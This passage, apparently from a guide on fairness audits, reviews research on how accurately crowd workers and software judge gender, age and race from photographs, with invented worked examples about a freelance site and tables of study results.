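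Comparable numbers for transgender men and nonbinary people are scarce, partly because researchers tend to reuse standard sets of face photographs. *Trans and Nonbinary Perspectives on Gender Diversity in Psychological Stimuli* notes that the available sets lack gender diversity, and *Gender Diversity in Emotion Research* (2024) describes an effort to build a new set because the existing ones were unsuitable. *Does gender expression matter in tailoring anti-smoking messages* (2026) sorted pictures of young adults by the identities that volunteers had reported or by the labels on stock photographs. Viewers were more likely to see people as transgender in the transgender group of pictures than in the masculine or feminine groups, but the researchers considered the sorting only partly effective. Because some of the labels came from a photo agency, the result doesn't measure how often viewers'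 judgments matched people's self-identification.

For nonbinary people and a form with two options, no experiment is necessary. Suppose 1% of the 1,000 sellers on the freelance site are nonbinary, and crowd workers label everyone "woman" or "man". With invented numbers, the results might be:

| Self-identified gender | Sellers | Labelled "woman" | Labelled "man" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
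| Woman | 495 | 480 | 15 | 97% |
| Man | 495 | 5 | 490 | 99% |
| Nonbinary | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0% |

The workers label 970 sellers correctly, so overall accuracy is 97%. They mislabel every nonbinary seller because the form has no correct option for that group. If they labeled every woman and man correctly, overall accuracy would rise to 99%, but accuracy for nonbinary sellers would still be zero. The audit also can't report how the search engine treats nonbinary sellers, because it has no row for them.

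Observers who can give answers other than "woman" or "man" still mostly choose one of those two. Van Berlekom, Wiens and Gustafsson Sendén, in *Toward Inclusive Research*, blended photographs of women and men in seven steps and asked 100 people in Stockholm to categorise the resulting 126 faces. Some could choose only "woman" or "man", some could also choose "other" or "I don't know", and some typed their answers. More than half of those with four options used one of the extra two at least once, mostly for androgynous faces. Only two of the 32 people with a text box wrote anything other than "woman" or "man".

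Blended faces have no gender identity, so the experiment can't show whether observers apply the label "other" to the people it fits. They may well not, because a nonbinary person need not look androgynous. Weißflog and Grigoryan (2023), in *Gender categorization and stereotypes beyond the binary*, likewise conclude that judging gender from a clearly masculine or feminine face probably leads to errors about transgender and gender-nonconforming people.

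False alarms are a bigger problem for a group this small. *Beyond She and He*, a 2025 review of research on gender-neutral pronouns, describes a study in which observers rated about 10% of the people they saw as nonbinary. If workers did that on the freelance site, they would label 100 sellers nonbinary, and at most ten of those could be, so the positive predictive value could not exceed 10%. Workers would presumably use the label less for ordinary profile pictures, but even at 2% they would apply it to 20 sellers and be wrong about at least half.

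### Open Images and "perceived gender presentation"

Another approach is to stop asking workers for a person's gender. Google's Open Images, a collection of about nine million pictures, originally included the labels "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl" for people. Schumann, Ricco and colleagues relabelled 100,000 of the pictures and released the result as More Inclusive Annotations for People, or MIAP (*A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness*, 2021).

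The original procedure left some people without labels. A program suggested labels for the whole picture, people confirmed them, and annotators then often drew boxes only around the most specific categories. If the program had suggested "woman" and "person" for a picture but not "man", the men in it could end up without a box. For MIAP, annotators drew a box around everyone, which raised the number of boxes from 357,870 to 454,331 and added boxes to about 30% of the pictures.

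Schumann and colleagues asked annotators to judge each person's "perceived gender presentation" as predominantly feminine, predominantly masculine or unknown. They told annotators to consider the person's whole appearance and gave examples that contradicted stereotypes, such as women with short hair. They left out "nonbinary" because, they argue, nobody can label gender identity from an image.

The new wording makes clear that the label records perceived gender, so the label suits an audit of whether a person-detection program misses people who look feminine more often than those who look masculine.

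MIAP's use of "predominantly feminine" instead of "woman" doesn't make observers any better at seeing what a person means to convey. Fisher's patients wore make-up and feminine hairstyles before surgery, and respondents still often took them for men. Under MIAP's rules, an annotator with the same impression would enter "predominantly masculine" for a woman who had done a good deal to look feminine. The label would accurately record the annotator's perception but would be misleading in an audit of how well a system serves women. The distinction between perception and gender is also sometimes lost in use. Schumann and colleagues converted "woman" to "predominantly feminine" to compare the old and new counts, and an auditor could just as easily make the reverse conversion.

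Annotators chose "unknown" for 179,612 people, 40% of the total. This group can include distant figures in a crowd as well as androgynous people close to the camera. Comparing people labelled feminine with those labelled masculine leaves this whole group out. In the released data, Schumann and colleagues also set gender presentation to "unknown" for everyone labelled young, as a precaution against people using the data to build gender classifiers. The experiments on children's faces are another reason to do this.

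Auditors can't use MIAP to find out whether a detector misses nonbinary people. Schumann and colleagues hold that gender identity should be used only where people can report it themselves, and the people in these Flickr photographs had no opportunity to do so.

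## How accurately observers judge age from a photograph

Observers who see a clear photograph of a cisgender adult nearly always get the gender right, but they usually get the age wrong by several years. Some of that error is common to most observers, and the rest varies from one observer to the next. An auditor needs to know the size of each part, because hiring more workers reduces only the part that varies.

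### Bias and spread

Suppose five crowd workers guess the ages of two sellers on the freelance site. The numbers are invented:

| Seller | Actual age | Guesses | Average guess | Bias | Spread | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 25 | 26, 28, 29, 31, 31 | 29 | +4 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Man | 45 | 39, 41, 45, 49, 51 | 45 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Bias is the average guess minus the person's actual age, so it is positive when observers guess too old on average. Spread is the average distance between the individual guesses and the average guess. Most researchers report the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the guesses and the actual age.

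The workers' guesses have a mean absolute error of 4 years for each seller. The workers largely agree about the woman's age, and all of them guess too high. They disagree more about the man's age, but their average guess is correct. Adding a hundred more workers would make the average guess for the man more reliable, but the average for the woman would stay at about 29, because averaging doesn't remove an error that the workers share.

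Ganel, Mazuz and colleagues (2026), in *A new framework for facial age estimation in humans and AIs*, argue that researchers have misread their own results by relying on the mean absolute error. Bias raises this error, so age estimates for a group of faces can seem imprecise even when observers agree and are all wrong in the same direction. Ganel and colleagues propose reporting bias and spread separately.

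They also describe spread as the true measure of accuracy, which is confusing in an audit because spread measures how closely workers agree. If every worker took a 70-year-old for 60, the spread would be zero and every label would be wrong. The mean absolute error is still useful to an auditor who pays for a single guess per photograph, since it reflects both the bias workers share and the differences between them.

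### Young faces look older and old faces look younger

Summarising earlier studies, Ganel and colleagues report that observers judge young adults about 4 years too old on average and old adults about 5 years too young. The usual explanation is that people who are unsure of an age guess closer to the middle of the range they have in mind, which is too old for a 20-year-old and too young for a 75-year-old.

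Their own two experiments show the same pattern. In the first, 30 students typed an age for each of 240 faces aged 20 to 79. In the second, 75 people recruited through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in online studies, did the same for 142 new faces spread evenly from 18 to 89. All the faces had neutral expressions, and participants saw each one once, with no time limit.

The regression results imply that the students' guesses were 4.7 years from the average guess for a face and 5.9 years from the person's actual age. For the Prolific workers, the figures were 5.4 and 7.0 years. The researchers had dropped the five Prolific workers whose guesses deviated most, so an auditor who keeps every worker would probably see somewhat more spread.

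The mean absolute error rose steadily with the age of the face in both experiments, as most earlier researchers had found. But the spread rose only until about age 60 and then fell, and it was modestly smaller for people in their seventies than for people in their sixties. Ganel and colleagues suggest that wrinkles, sagging skin and changes in the shape of the face accumulate in old age and give observers more cues.

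Observers agree more closely about the age of a 75-year-old than of a 60-year-old, but the age they agree on is several years too low. Adding workers improves estimates most for middle-aged faces, where guesses vary a good deal and the bias is small. All the faces in both experiments were White, so we can't tell from the results whether observers make larger errors about some racial groups than others.

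### Passport photographs and the pull of the preceding face

In a set of a few dozen faces, one person who has aged unusually badly can distort the result for a whole age group. *Two sources of bias explain errors in facial age estimation* (Clifford, Watson and White, 2018) avoided this by using 3,968 Australian passport photographs, with 31 men and 31 women for every year of age from 7 to 70. The set excluded people with glasses or an open mouth. Each observer judged 384 faces, one at a time. A third of these were unobstructed, and grey patches hid a third or a half of the image in the rest.

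For unobstructed faces, the students in the first experiment had a root-mean-square error of 8.4 years. This measure is the square root of the average squared error, so it gives large errors extra weight. If the errors follow a bell curve, 8.4 corresponds to a mean absolute error of about 6.7 years, close to the Prolific workers' 7.0, so the two studies agree better than they first appear to. Hiding a third of the image raised the root-mean-square error to 9.6 years, and hiding half raised it to 10.8.

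The observers also guessed too high when the previous face was older than the current one, and too low when it was younger. This pull reached 3.3 years when the two people were about 31 years apart, and it was weaker for smaller and larger gaps. If *d* is the age of the previous person minus the age of the current one, the fitted curve is:

pull = 3.3 × (*d*/31) × exp[(1 − (*d*/31)²)/2]

Observers judge a 30-year-old to be about 3.3 years older when the face follows a 60-year-old's, and about 1.7 years younger when it follows a 20-year-old's. These figures combine clear and partly hidden faces. The effect grew as the researchers hid more of the face, so it is weaker for a clear photograph. A second group of observers, aged 34 to 59, showed much the same effect.

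Clifford and colleagues write that the pull and the general lean towards middle age together account for about 95% of the variance in age estimates. That figure must describe averages over many guesses, not individual guesses, because even at its peak of 3.3 years, the pull accounts for less than a sixth of the squared error when the typical error is 8.4 years. The 95% also includes variation due to the faces' different ages.

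### What the pull means for batches of images

Crowd workers often label dozens of photographs in a row. Suppose the auditor of the freelance site sorts the sellers' photographs by trade, and most web designers are in their twenties while most bookkeepers are in their fifties. A 50-year-old designer will usually appear after someone much younger. If that person is 25, then by the fitted curve workers will guess her age about 3 years lower. A 50-year-old bookkeeper will mostly appear after people his own age, which won't lower their guesses. The audit would then undercount older designers because of the order of the photographs.

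The third passport experiment tested something close to this. Students judged one block of photographs of people aged 7 to 38 and another of people aged 39 to 70, and the researchers compared the guesses for faces at the boundary. A face looked older among older faces, but the difference was statistically significant only when patches hid part of the image. Sorted batches probably do little harm with large, clear photographs and more with small or dark ones.

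An auditor also can't correct for batches by adding a fixed number of years, because earlier faces can bias a judgment in either direction. A single old face makes the next face look older, but Clifford and colleagues cite experiments in which people looked at old faces for longer and then saw a middle-aged face as younger.

Shuffling all the sellers together, in a different order for each worker, is better. The 50-year-old designer then follows different people for different workers, so averaging the guesses cancels much of the pull from the preceding faces. Because the trades are mixed, her trade also stops affecting her label.

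Shuffling the photographs doesn't remove the bias towards middle age, though. A young face will still usually follow an older one, because most of the other people are older. With ages spread evenly from 7 to 70, as in the passport experiment, the curve implies that random ordering adds about 1.7 years on average to estimates of a 20-year-old's age. The seemingly fixed habit of overestimating young people's ages may therefore come partly from judging one face after another.

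Other faces on the screen also affect age guesses. Awad, Clifford and colleagues (2020), in *Asymmetric contextual effects in age perception*, showed students a face for two seconds, either alone or between two others, and asked them to guess that person's age. Two younger faces alongside lowered the guess by about a year, and two older ones raised it by about 0.4 years. The result was similar with East Asian faces. Younger faces may have had more influence because the students were young. These effects are small, but an auditor can easily avoid them by showing one picture per page instead of a grid.

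### Observers, smiles, make-up and masks

Observers seem to have little advantage in judging the ages of people in their own age group. In *Let me guess how old you are* (2012), Voelkle, Ebner and colleagues had 154 adults of different ages judge the ages of 171 people, each photographed with five expressions. As Ganel and colleagues describe the results, observers' absolute errors were no smaller for their own age group, and they had only a partial advantage in bias. Clifford and colleagues found a hint of an own-age advantage. Both of their groups judged younger faces better, but the difference was smaller in the older group. Recruiting workers to match the sellers' ages would probably help an auditor very little.

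Differences between individual observers are much larger. Davis and Attard‐Johnson (2022), in *Your ID, please?*, asked 68 people to judge the ages of women aged 18 to 21. One observer's guesses averaged 2.3 years too low and another's 15 years too high. Only eight of the 68 were within a year of the correct age on average. If an auditor has one worker judge all the photographs of designers and another judge all those of bookkeepers, an apparent age difference between the occupations could easily be a difference between the two workers.

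Smiling makes people look older in photographs, contrary to common belief, apparently because it creases the skin around the eyes. Ganel and colleagues report that the effect is smaller for older people. Laboratory experiments usually use faces with neutral expressions, but people often smile in profile pictures, so crowd workers may overestimate young sellers' ages by more than the experiments suggest.

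In an experiment that Davis and Attard‐Johnson cite, full make-up made women of 40 and 50 look about 1.5 years younger and women of 20 look 1.4 years older. Make-up increases the contrast between facial features and skin, which is a sign of youth, but observers may also associate make-up on a young face with adulthood.

Davis and Attard‐Johnson had volunteers photograph themselves at home with and without make-up and a face mask. Observers overestimated the age of bare faces by about 2 years and of masked faces by about 4. Make-up alone also raised the estimates, but adding it to a mask made no clear further difference.

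It is less certain whether observers judge women's ages less accurately than men's. Davis and Attard‐Johnson cite Voelkle and colleagues as finding lower accuracy for women's faces, while Ganel and colleagues cite the same study as finding smaller bias for women's faces. Both could be true if guesses about women's ages vary more.

### A 27-year-old in the wrong age bracket

Many labelling forms ask for an age band instead of a number, so a small bias can put someone near the edge of a band in the wrong one. Clifford and colleagues cite a study in which shopkeepers judged 38% of the 16-year-old boys and 56% of the 16-year-old girls to be at least 18, the legal drinking age.

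Suppose a seller on the freelance site is 27, and workers' guesses of her age follow a bell curve with a mean of 31 and a standard deviation of 7 years. (On a bell curve, the Prolific workers' average distance of 5.4 years corresponds to a standard deviation of 6.8.) The bias of 4 years and standard deviation of 7 give a root-mean-square error of √(4² + 7²), or 8.1 years, close to the 8.4 in the passport study.

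The form offers the brackets 18 to 29, 30 to 44, 45 to 59, and 60 and over. The site admits only adults, so a worker who thinks she is under 30 will choose the first bracket, which is correct. The cut-off of 30 is one year, or one seventh of a standard deviation, below the average guess. About 44% of a bell curve lies below that point, so a single worker has about a 44% chance of choosing the right bracket.

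The auditor might ask for ages in years, average them and then assign the bracket. If the workers' guesses vary independently, the standard deviation of the average is 7 divided by the square root of the number of workers:

| Workers | Chance that the average guess is under 30 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 44% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 25 | 24% |
| 100 | 8% |
| 400 | 0.2% |

Hiring more workers makes the auditor more likely to get the wrong answer. With 400 workers, she would almost certainly put this woman in the wrong bracket, 30 to 44, and the label would look trustworthy because repeated runs would agree closely.

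The exact spread makes little difference here. Observers disagree less about young faces than about middle-aged ones, so a spread of 7 years may be too large for a 27-year-old. But even with a spread of 5 years, a single worker would be right only 42% of the time.

A large crowd does help if the bias isn't enough to put someone in the wrong age bracket. If workers guess 26 on average for a 22-year-old, with the same standard deviation, each worker chooses the right bracket about 72% of the time, and the average of 25 workers' guesses is in the right bracket more than 99% of the time. The bias mainly causes errors for people in their late twenties, whom workers place a bracket too high, and people in their early sixties, whom they place a bracket too low. A count of sellers over 60 would therefore probably be too low.

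When a large crowd judges a 27-year-old seller to be over 30, it gets the seller's chronological age wrong, but its label is still the right one for an audit of how clients treat sellers who *look* over 30.

### People compared with software

Dulhanty and Wong (2019), in *Auditing ImageNet*, used a program to estimate the ages of faces in a well-known part of ImageNet, and it put only 1.7% of them above the age of 60. The program's developers had tuned it on crowd workers' guesses, about 38 per photograph. In a separate test, its mean absolute error was 5.2 years overall but 8.4 for people aged 60 and over. If the program reproduced people's tendency to underestimate the ages of old people, the true share was higher than 1.7%.

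The best programs have since become much more accurate. Ganel and colleagues tested ten freely available programs on the 240 faces that the students had judged. The most accurate, MiVOLO v2, estimated chronological age with a mean absolute error of 2.8 years for young adults, 3.5 for the middle-aged and 3.3 for the old, compared with an average of 5.9 for individual students. Its bias was under 2 years in every age group.

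Accuracy depends heavily on the program. DeepFace, another of the ten, underestimated the ages of people between 60 and 79 by about 21 years on average. Its mean absolute error for them was also about 21 years, so it must have underestimated nearly all of their ages. An auditor who used it would identify hardly any people as older.

The ten programs' estimates of a face varied somewhat less than the students' (4.1 years against 4.7), but the programs were more biased about people over 40. For people in their seventies, the students' estimates also varied less. Ganel and colleagues suspect that the programs were trained on too few old faces. Comparing the variation needs some care because the software figure measures disagreement between ten programs, while an auditor normally uses one. Running that program again on the same picture gives the same error.

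The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, tests commercial programs on a far larger scale. NIST found in 2014 that the most accurate program had a mean absolute error of 4.3 years on visa photographs and came within five years of the true age for 67% of the people pictured. By 2024 the lowest error on the same kind of photograph had fallen to 3.1 years.

*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024; updated August 2025) reports results for age-estimation software on about 11 million official photographs. For people aged 18 to 24, the lowest mean absolute error ranged from 1.9 years on police mugshots to 2.6 years on visa photographs. Based on the trend lines from the two experiments by Ganel and colleagues, human error for a 21-year-old was roughly 4 to 6 years. That is much larger, although the comparison is rough because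 the photographs were different.

Hanaoka and colleagues found no program that was best at everything. The least accurate program was off by 10.5 years on the visa photographs. Most programs did worse on webcam pictures from border crossings than on carefully posed photographs. Profile pictures are even less uniform than the webcam pictures. Glasses increased the errors of several programs, and errors were generally larger for women.

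Errors also differed by region of birth, which Hanaoka and colleagues use as a stand-in for ethnicity. Innovatrics's program, which had the lowest error on mugshots, classified 17% of 17-year-old women born in East Africa as 25 or older, compared with 1.4% of those born in East Asia and 2% of those born in Eastern Europe. In an audit that compares people by race and age together, such a program would put far more young women into an older bracket in one group than in another.

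These gaps are shrinking. By May 2026 Innovatrics had brought its mean absolute error for East African men and women below 3.5 years, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. But Singal (2026) reports in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case* that the programs' rankings still change with the people tested, the image resolution and the age threshold. Before using one of these programs, an auditor should test it on photographs like those in her audit, of people whose birth dates she knows, and check the errors separately for each group she plans to compare.

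## How often observers' racial labels match self-identification

No document establishes a person's race the way a birth certificate establishes age, so researchers usually compare an observer's label with the person's own answer. When strangers see a photograph of an American who identifies only as Black or only as White, they nearly always choose the matching label. Their labels match less often for Latinos, and much less often for people who identify with more than one race. For those groups, how often the labels match depends a good deal on which answers the form allows.

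### Dating profiles from four cities

*Shades of Race* (Feliciano, 2016) used pictures that people had chosen to represent themselves, so it is the closest match to an audit of profile photographs. In the spring of 2011, Feliciano's assistants collected profiles from the dating site Match.com. The daters lived in or near Los Angeles, Chicago, Atlanta or New York, and described themselves as White, Black or Latino, alone or in combination. The site let them tick as many of nine boxes as they liked.

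Twenty-nine students at a university in Southern California then guessed each dater's race from the photographs. They could answer White, Asian, Latino, Black, "other" or "don't know", and could write in a mixture under "other". Feliciano told them to ignore the rest of the profile. At least seven students judged each dater, and 4,676 daters had enough usable answers to analyse.

On average, 97% of observers classed a self-identified Black dater as Black, 92% classed a White dater as White, and 80% classed a Latino dater as Latino. Another 11% took the Latino dater for White and 5% for Black. The share of observers who matched a dater's self-identification also varied more among Latino daters than within the other two groups. Almost all observers classed some Latino daters as Latino, while hardly any did so for others.

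Feliciano turned the answers into a consensus label when at least 60% of a dater's observers chose the same category. With seven answers, that takes five students. These are the results, in percent:

| Dater's own answer | Daters | White | Black | Latino | Mixed or no consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White only | 1,458 | 92.7 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 5.9 |
| Black only | 1,336 | 0.2 | 98.1 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
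| Latino only | 1,158 | 4.8 | 3.1 | 81.4 | 10.6 |
| Black and White | 42 | 2.4 | 57.1 | 4.8 | 35.7 |
| Black and Latino | 102 | 0.0 | 73.5 | 7.8 | 18.6 |
| Latino and White | 213 | 21.6 | 0.0 | 48.4 | 30.0 |
| Black and other | 221 | 5.9 | 71.0 | 5.4 | 17.6 |
| White and other | 93 | 48.4 | 3.2 | 15.1 | 33.3 |
| Other combinations | 53 | 7.5 | 9.4 | 60.4 | 22.6 |

The rows show sensitivity, and the columns show positive predictive value, which an auditor needs just as much. By these percentages, about 1,613 daters received the consensus label "Black". About 81% of them identify only as Black, and another 16% ticked Black along with something else. The label's positive predictive value is therefore 81% or 97%, depending on whether the auditor counts the second group as Black. The auditor has to decide that before she can say how accurate her workers are.

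Feliciano sampled similar numbers of White, Black and Latino daters, and a real site may have a very different mix. Suppose 900 sellers on the freelance site identify as White and 100 as Latino, and a single worker judges each photograph with the average error rates of Feliciano's students. The worker will label about 80 of the Latino sellers Latino, but also about 56 of the White sellers, so only 59% of the "Latino" labels will match the sellers' own answers. The 60% rule would raise that to 88% but leave about 63 sellers without a clear label.

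Crowd workers may do worse than these students on Latino faces. The students lived in a region with a very large Latino population, and the group included more Latino students than White male or Black students. Some may also have glanced at the profile text. Feliciano thinks this was rare, because the students worked quickly and labelled some daters Black whose usernames contained Spanish first names.

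The very high figure for Black daters may partly reflect how other people's labels shape identity over the years. Feliciano points out that many people who identify only as Black may have mixed ancestry, and may identify as Black because others see them that way.

### Skin colour

The students also compared each dater's skin with a chart of ten hands, from very light to very dark, and judged nose shape, lip shape and hair type. Feliciano used these ratings to estimate how much each feature affected the consensus label when the others stayed the same.

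Skin colour affected observers' labels most. Compared with light skin, dark skin raised the probability of the label "Black" by 76 percentage points. Medium skin made "White" 34 points less likely and "Latino" 24 points more likely. Braided or kinky hair made "White" 30 points less likely, mostly because observers then disagreed on the label, and full lips made it 16 points less likely. Nose shape made no clear difference.

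Observers are therefore more likely to mislabel people whose skin tone is unusual for their group. In Feliciano's model, self-identified White daters have a better than 90% chance of being labeled "White", but this falls to 63% for those with medium skin. Medium skin raises the chance of a matching label for Latino daters, to 92%. People who tick both "Black" and "Latino" have a 76% chance of being labeled "Black" overall, but only an 8% chance if they have medium skin and the most common hair and lip types.

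Some combinations of features can also make a person hard to classify. Someone with light skin, full lips and braided or kinky hair has a 74% chance of being classified as mixed. Someone with dark skin, thin lips and straight hair has a 50% chance of being classified as Black, 28% as Latino and 22% as mixed. Feliciano concludes that a "dark-skin rule" describes these judgements better than the one-drop rule, since a photograph shows complexion but not family history.

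The size of the skin-colour effect is uncertain. The same students judged both skin and race, which probably made the effect look larger, since a student who had already decided that a man was Black may have matched him to a darker hand. Feliciano also had to widen her "light" and "dark" groups to run the analysis, which made the effect look smaller. When she had divided the daters into thirds, no dark-skinned dater was labelled "White" and no light-skinned dater was labelled "Black".

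### People who identify with more than one race

Of the daters, 724 selected more than one race. Observers could record a mixture only by answering "other", and at least 60% of them chose that answer for only three people in the entire sample. They usually picked a single race or disagreed about which one.

Of the 42 daters who identified as both Black and White, observers labeled 24 (57%) "Black". (Feliciano's text gives 59%, but her table doesn't support that.) Because the sample is so small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 71%.

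Herman (2010), in *Do You See What I Am?*, had college students judge the race of adolescents from yearbook photographs. The students saw close to half of the multiracial adolescents as a single race. They nearly always saw adolescents who identified as Black as Black, though not always as multiracial. They noticed mixed ancestry far more often than Feliciano's observers did, probably in part because Feliciano's form had no box for it.

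A box of its own doesn't make "multiracial" an easy answer, however. In the first of six experiments in *Natural ambiguities*, Chen and Hamilton (2012) asked 134 students to sort faces as quickly as possible by pressing a key for Black, White or Multiracial. Four of the twelve faces were morphs, each a computer blend of one Black and one White face, and all the pictures hid hair and clothing. The percentages of answers were:

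| Face | "Black" | "Multiracial" | "White" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 79 | 20 | 1 |
| Black-White morph | 9 | 58 | 33 |
| White | 2 | 7 | 91 |

A correct "Multiracial" answer took about 1.3 seconds, compared with 0.9 for a correct "Black" or "White". The pattern held for photographs of real biracial people and for Asian-White faces. Students who were given something else to think about, or less time, used "Multiracial" less consistently but did as well as before on the other faces. Chen and Hamilton conclude that Americans use the single-race categories automatically, through practice, but have to work out the multiracial one.

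"Correct" here means only that the answer matched the researchers' own category for the face. Chen and Hamilton call such answers "concordant" rather than "accurate" because they did not want to define a person's race by what observers agree on or by how the person identifies.

The 20% in the first row is a problem for an auditor who adds a "multiracial" box. If the freelance site has 780 White sellers, 200 Black sellers and 20 who identify as Black and White, and its workers answer as these students did, they will label about 107 sellers multiracial, but only 12 of them identify as Black and White. Workers who can see hair and take their time should be more accurate, but they would need to be much more accurate for most of their "multiracial" labels to be right.

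Ancestry and identity don't always match either. Meyers and colleagues cite a 2015 Pew Research Center survey in which only 39% of American adults with a mixed racial background considered themselves multiracial. A worker who correctly notices that a man has one Black and one White parent may still give him a label he would not choose. Across three studies, Meyers and colleagues also found that raters couldn't judge from a biracial person's photograph how much being biracial mattered to that person, although earlier researchers had found that people could make this kind of judgment about Black and Latino faces.

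### Do biracial people look Black or White?

Psychologists have long disagreed about how observers categorize people with one Black and one White parent. Some expect hypodescent, which means assigning a person of mixed descent to whichever parent's group has lower status. In *Black + White = Black*, Peery and Bodenhausen (2008) had people study ambiguous faces alongside short profiles, some of which mentioned a multiracial background, and then answer quickly whether each face was Black or not and White or not. People answered "Black" more often when the profile mentioned a mixed background. Ho, Sidanius and colleagues ran five experiments on whether people see biracial faces as belonging equally to both parents' groups, and also found a lean towards the lower-status group.

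Chen and Hamilton's students, by contrast, called the morphs White more than three times as often as Black. In *Black + White = Not White*, Chen, Pauker and colleagues (2018) removed the answer options. They asked 41 students to sort photographs of eight Black, eight White and eight real biracial people by race into as many piles as they liked, and to name each pile. Students put the biracial faces in a pile called "Latino" 43% of the time, "Middle Eastern" 17%, "Black" 10%, "multiracial" 8% and "White" 6%.

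The results look less contradictory side by side. The figures are percentages of observers' answers about Black-White faces or daters:

| Study | Pictures | Answers allowed | Black | White | Latino | Multiracial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Hamilton | Morphs, no hair | Black, White, Multiracial | 9 | 33 | not offered | 58 |
| Chen and colleagues | Real faces, no hair | Any | 10 | 6 | 43 | 8 |
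| Feliciano | Dating photographs | White, Asian, Latino, Black, other | 67 | 14 | 15 | 4 at most |

Part of the disagreement comes from the answer options. If the only choices are Black and White, an observer who thinks a face looks Latino still has to pick one of them. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Hypodescent Patterns* (Young, Sanchez and colleagues, 2021) combined published results and found that observers given two options tended to assign multiracial people to their lower-status racial group, a pattern called hypodescent. Observers given more options tended not to choose that group.

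Information about ancestry also affects racial labels. Young and colleagues found hypodescent when researchers described a person's parents instead of showing a face. Observers can then label someone "Black" by applying a rule about descent, without seeing the person. Nicolas varied ancestry and appearance in *Looking Black or Looking Back?* and found that both changed people's answers, but appearance had the larger effect. Crowd workers normally have only the picture, so experiments that supplied a family history are less informative about their labels.

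The choice of faces may explain much of the remaining disagreement between experiments. Feliciano suggests that earlier experiments disagreed because their photographs showed people with different features, which nobody had measured. When Meyers and colleagues asked 33 biracial people to rate their own looks from 1 (very White) to 7 (very Black), the answers covered the entire scale. An experimenter who picks four or eight faces from such a range can get either result by chance.

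Morphs avoid that problem because they are halfway between two parent faces, but few real people look like an exact average. Observers who must choose between Black and White answer "Black" more often for photographs of real biracial people than for computer-generated faces.

Young and colleagues found hypodescent for male faces but not for female ones, while the sorting experiment found the opposite. Students in that experiment called biracial women Black 21% of the time and White 4%, but called biracial men Black 3% of the time and White 7%. These figures come from only four women and four men, so the pattern may well be particular to those eight people.

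Chen and colleagues propose that observers mainly decide that a biracial person is not White, and only then settle on a particular minority group. In a further experiment, students who answered yes or no to one category at a time were quickest to rule out "White". Chen and five co-authors (2023) pooled 14 studies of 4,001 White Americans and found that they kept ambiguous faces out of the White category whether they chose from two options, chose from three or wrote their own answer. That finding may not extend to other observers. Black children in a study reported in Duke Today's *How People Perceive Multiracial Faces Isn't Always So Black and White* (2023) called biracial faces White more often than Black.

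A memory test in which race was not mentioned supports the idea that observers see biracial people as a separate group. Chen and colleagues showed 72 students the faces of nine men, each with several statements attributed to him, and later asked who had said what. People tend to confuse speakers whom they put in the same category. The students confused biracial men with Black men about as often as with White men and, after adjusting for chance, confused them most often with other biracial men.

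Feliciano's 67% is the most relevant of these figures for an audit of profile pictures, because it comes from real photographs that include hair and clothes and from a form like those auditors use. However, it is based on only 42 people. An auditor can expect workers to call many biracial sellers Black, but the label doesn't reliably show how a particular biracial seller identifies.

### What neighbours told the census

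People who know a person might identify their race more accurately than strangers with a photograph, who do badly on some groups. US census records can be used to test this, because when a household doesn't respond, a census-taker can ask a proxy, such as a neighbour, a rental agent or the building manager. Porter, Liebler and Noon (2015), in *An outside view*, linked the records of 3,678,892 people for whom a proxy had answered in one census (2000 or 2010) and their own household in the other. They kept only cases in which the proxy knew the person's first and last name.

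The proxy's report of race and Hispanic origin matched the household's for 90% of these people. That average says little about small groups, because 70% of the people were White and not Hispanic. The rates for separate groups, leaving out Hispanics, were:

| Household's answer | People | Proxy matched |
|---|---|---|
| White | 2,582,994 | 98% |
| Black | 564,949 | 94% |
| Asian | 98,989 | 88% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 45,228 | 62% |
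| Pacific Islander | 5,196 | 62% |
| Black and White | 14,973 | 36% |
| Asian and White | 10,570 | 27% |
| American Indian and White | 19,064 | 8% |

For the last three groups, the rates were this low even though Porter and colleagues counted any answer with more than one race as a match. The proxies' errors also differed by group. They reported 35% of the Black and White group as only Black and 23% as only White, whereas they reported 46% of the Asian and White group and 78% of the American Indian and White group as White.

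Students with a photograph matched Black daters' own answers slightly more often than proxies matched Black households' answers, even though a neighbour sees the home and family and knows the name. The comparison isn't quite fair to the neighbours, because the two census reports were ten years apart and some households, especially those with Native American or multiracial people, change their answers over that time. One person also usually fills in the form for everyone at the address. Still, the similar rates for Black and White people suggest that observers can get most of the information they need about these two groups from appearance alone.

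Proxies correctly reported whether someone was Hispanic in 86% of cases, slightly above the 80% of Feliciano's students who recognised a Latino dater. Names probably helped the proxies, but crowd workers who see only a face do not know the person's surname.

### Asian, Native American and Middle Eastern people

Feliciano's team did not code the photographs of people who identified only as Asian, so her study doesn't measure how often observers recognise them as Asian. Earlier results for Asian Americans vary widely. Porter and colleagues cite one study of adolescents in which observers' labels matched self-identification for 96% of Asians. In another, interviewers could answer only "white", "black" or "other", and chose "other" for 76% of Asians and Pacific Islanders. Herman found that observers' labels matched self-identification less often for Asian adolescents than for Black or White ones.

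Match rates also depend on how broad the categories are. Porter and colleagues counted it as a match if a household wrote "Korean" and the proxy said "Vietnamese", since both are Asian. Workers labeling FairFace have to separate East Asian from Southeast Asian faces, so the same two answers would count as an error there. An 88% match on "Asian" doesn't measure how well workers can make that finer distinction.

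Observers do much worse with Native Americans. The interviewers who had to choose between "white", "black" and "other" put only 11% of American Indians in "other". Census proxies reported as White a quarter of the people whose households reported them as American Indian. Location seems to help observers more than faces do. Proxies were more likely to match the household's answer in areas with more American Indians, and death certificates are more likely to record people as American Indian if they die on or near a reservation. A cropped profile photograph doesn't show location. FairFace has no Native American category, so its workers mislabel every Native American.

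There is little evidence on how often observers' labels match self-identification for Middle Eastern people. They were among the groups that Herman's observers matched less often. Few large datasets are available to check this, because the US census long counted Middle Eastern people as White and the federal standard gave them their own category only in 2024. In the sorting experiment, students labeled 17% of biracial faces "Middle Eastern", so workers offered that option will probably apply it to many people who are not Middle Eastern.

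### How the list of categories changes the result

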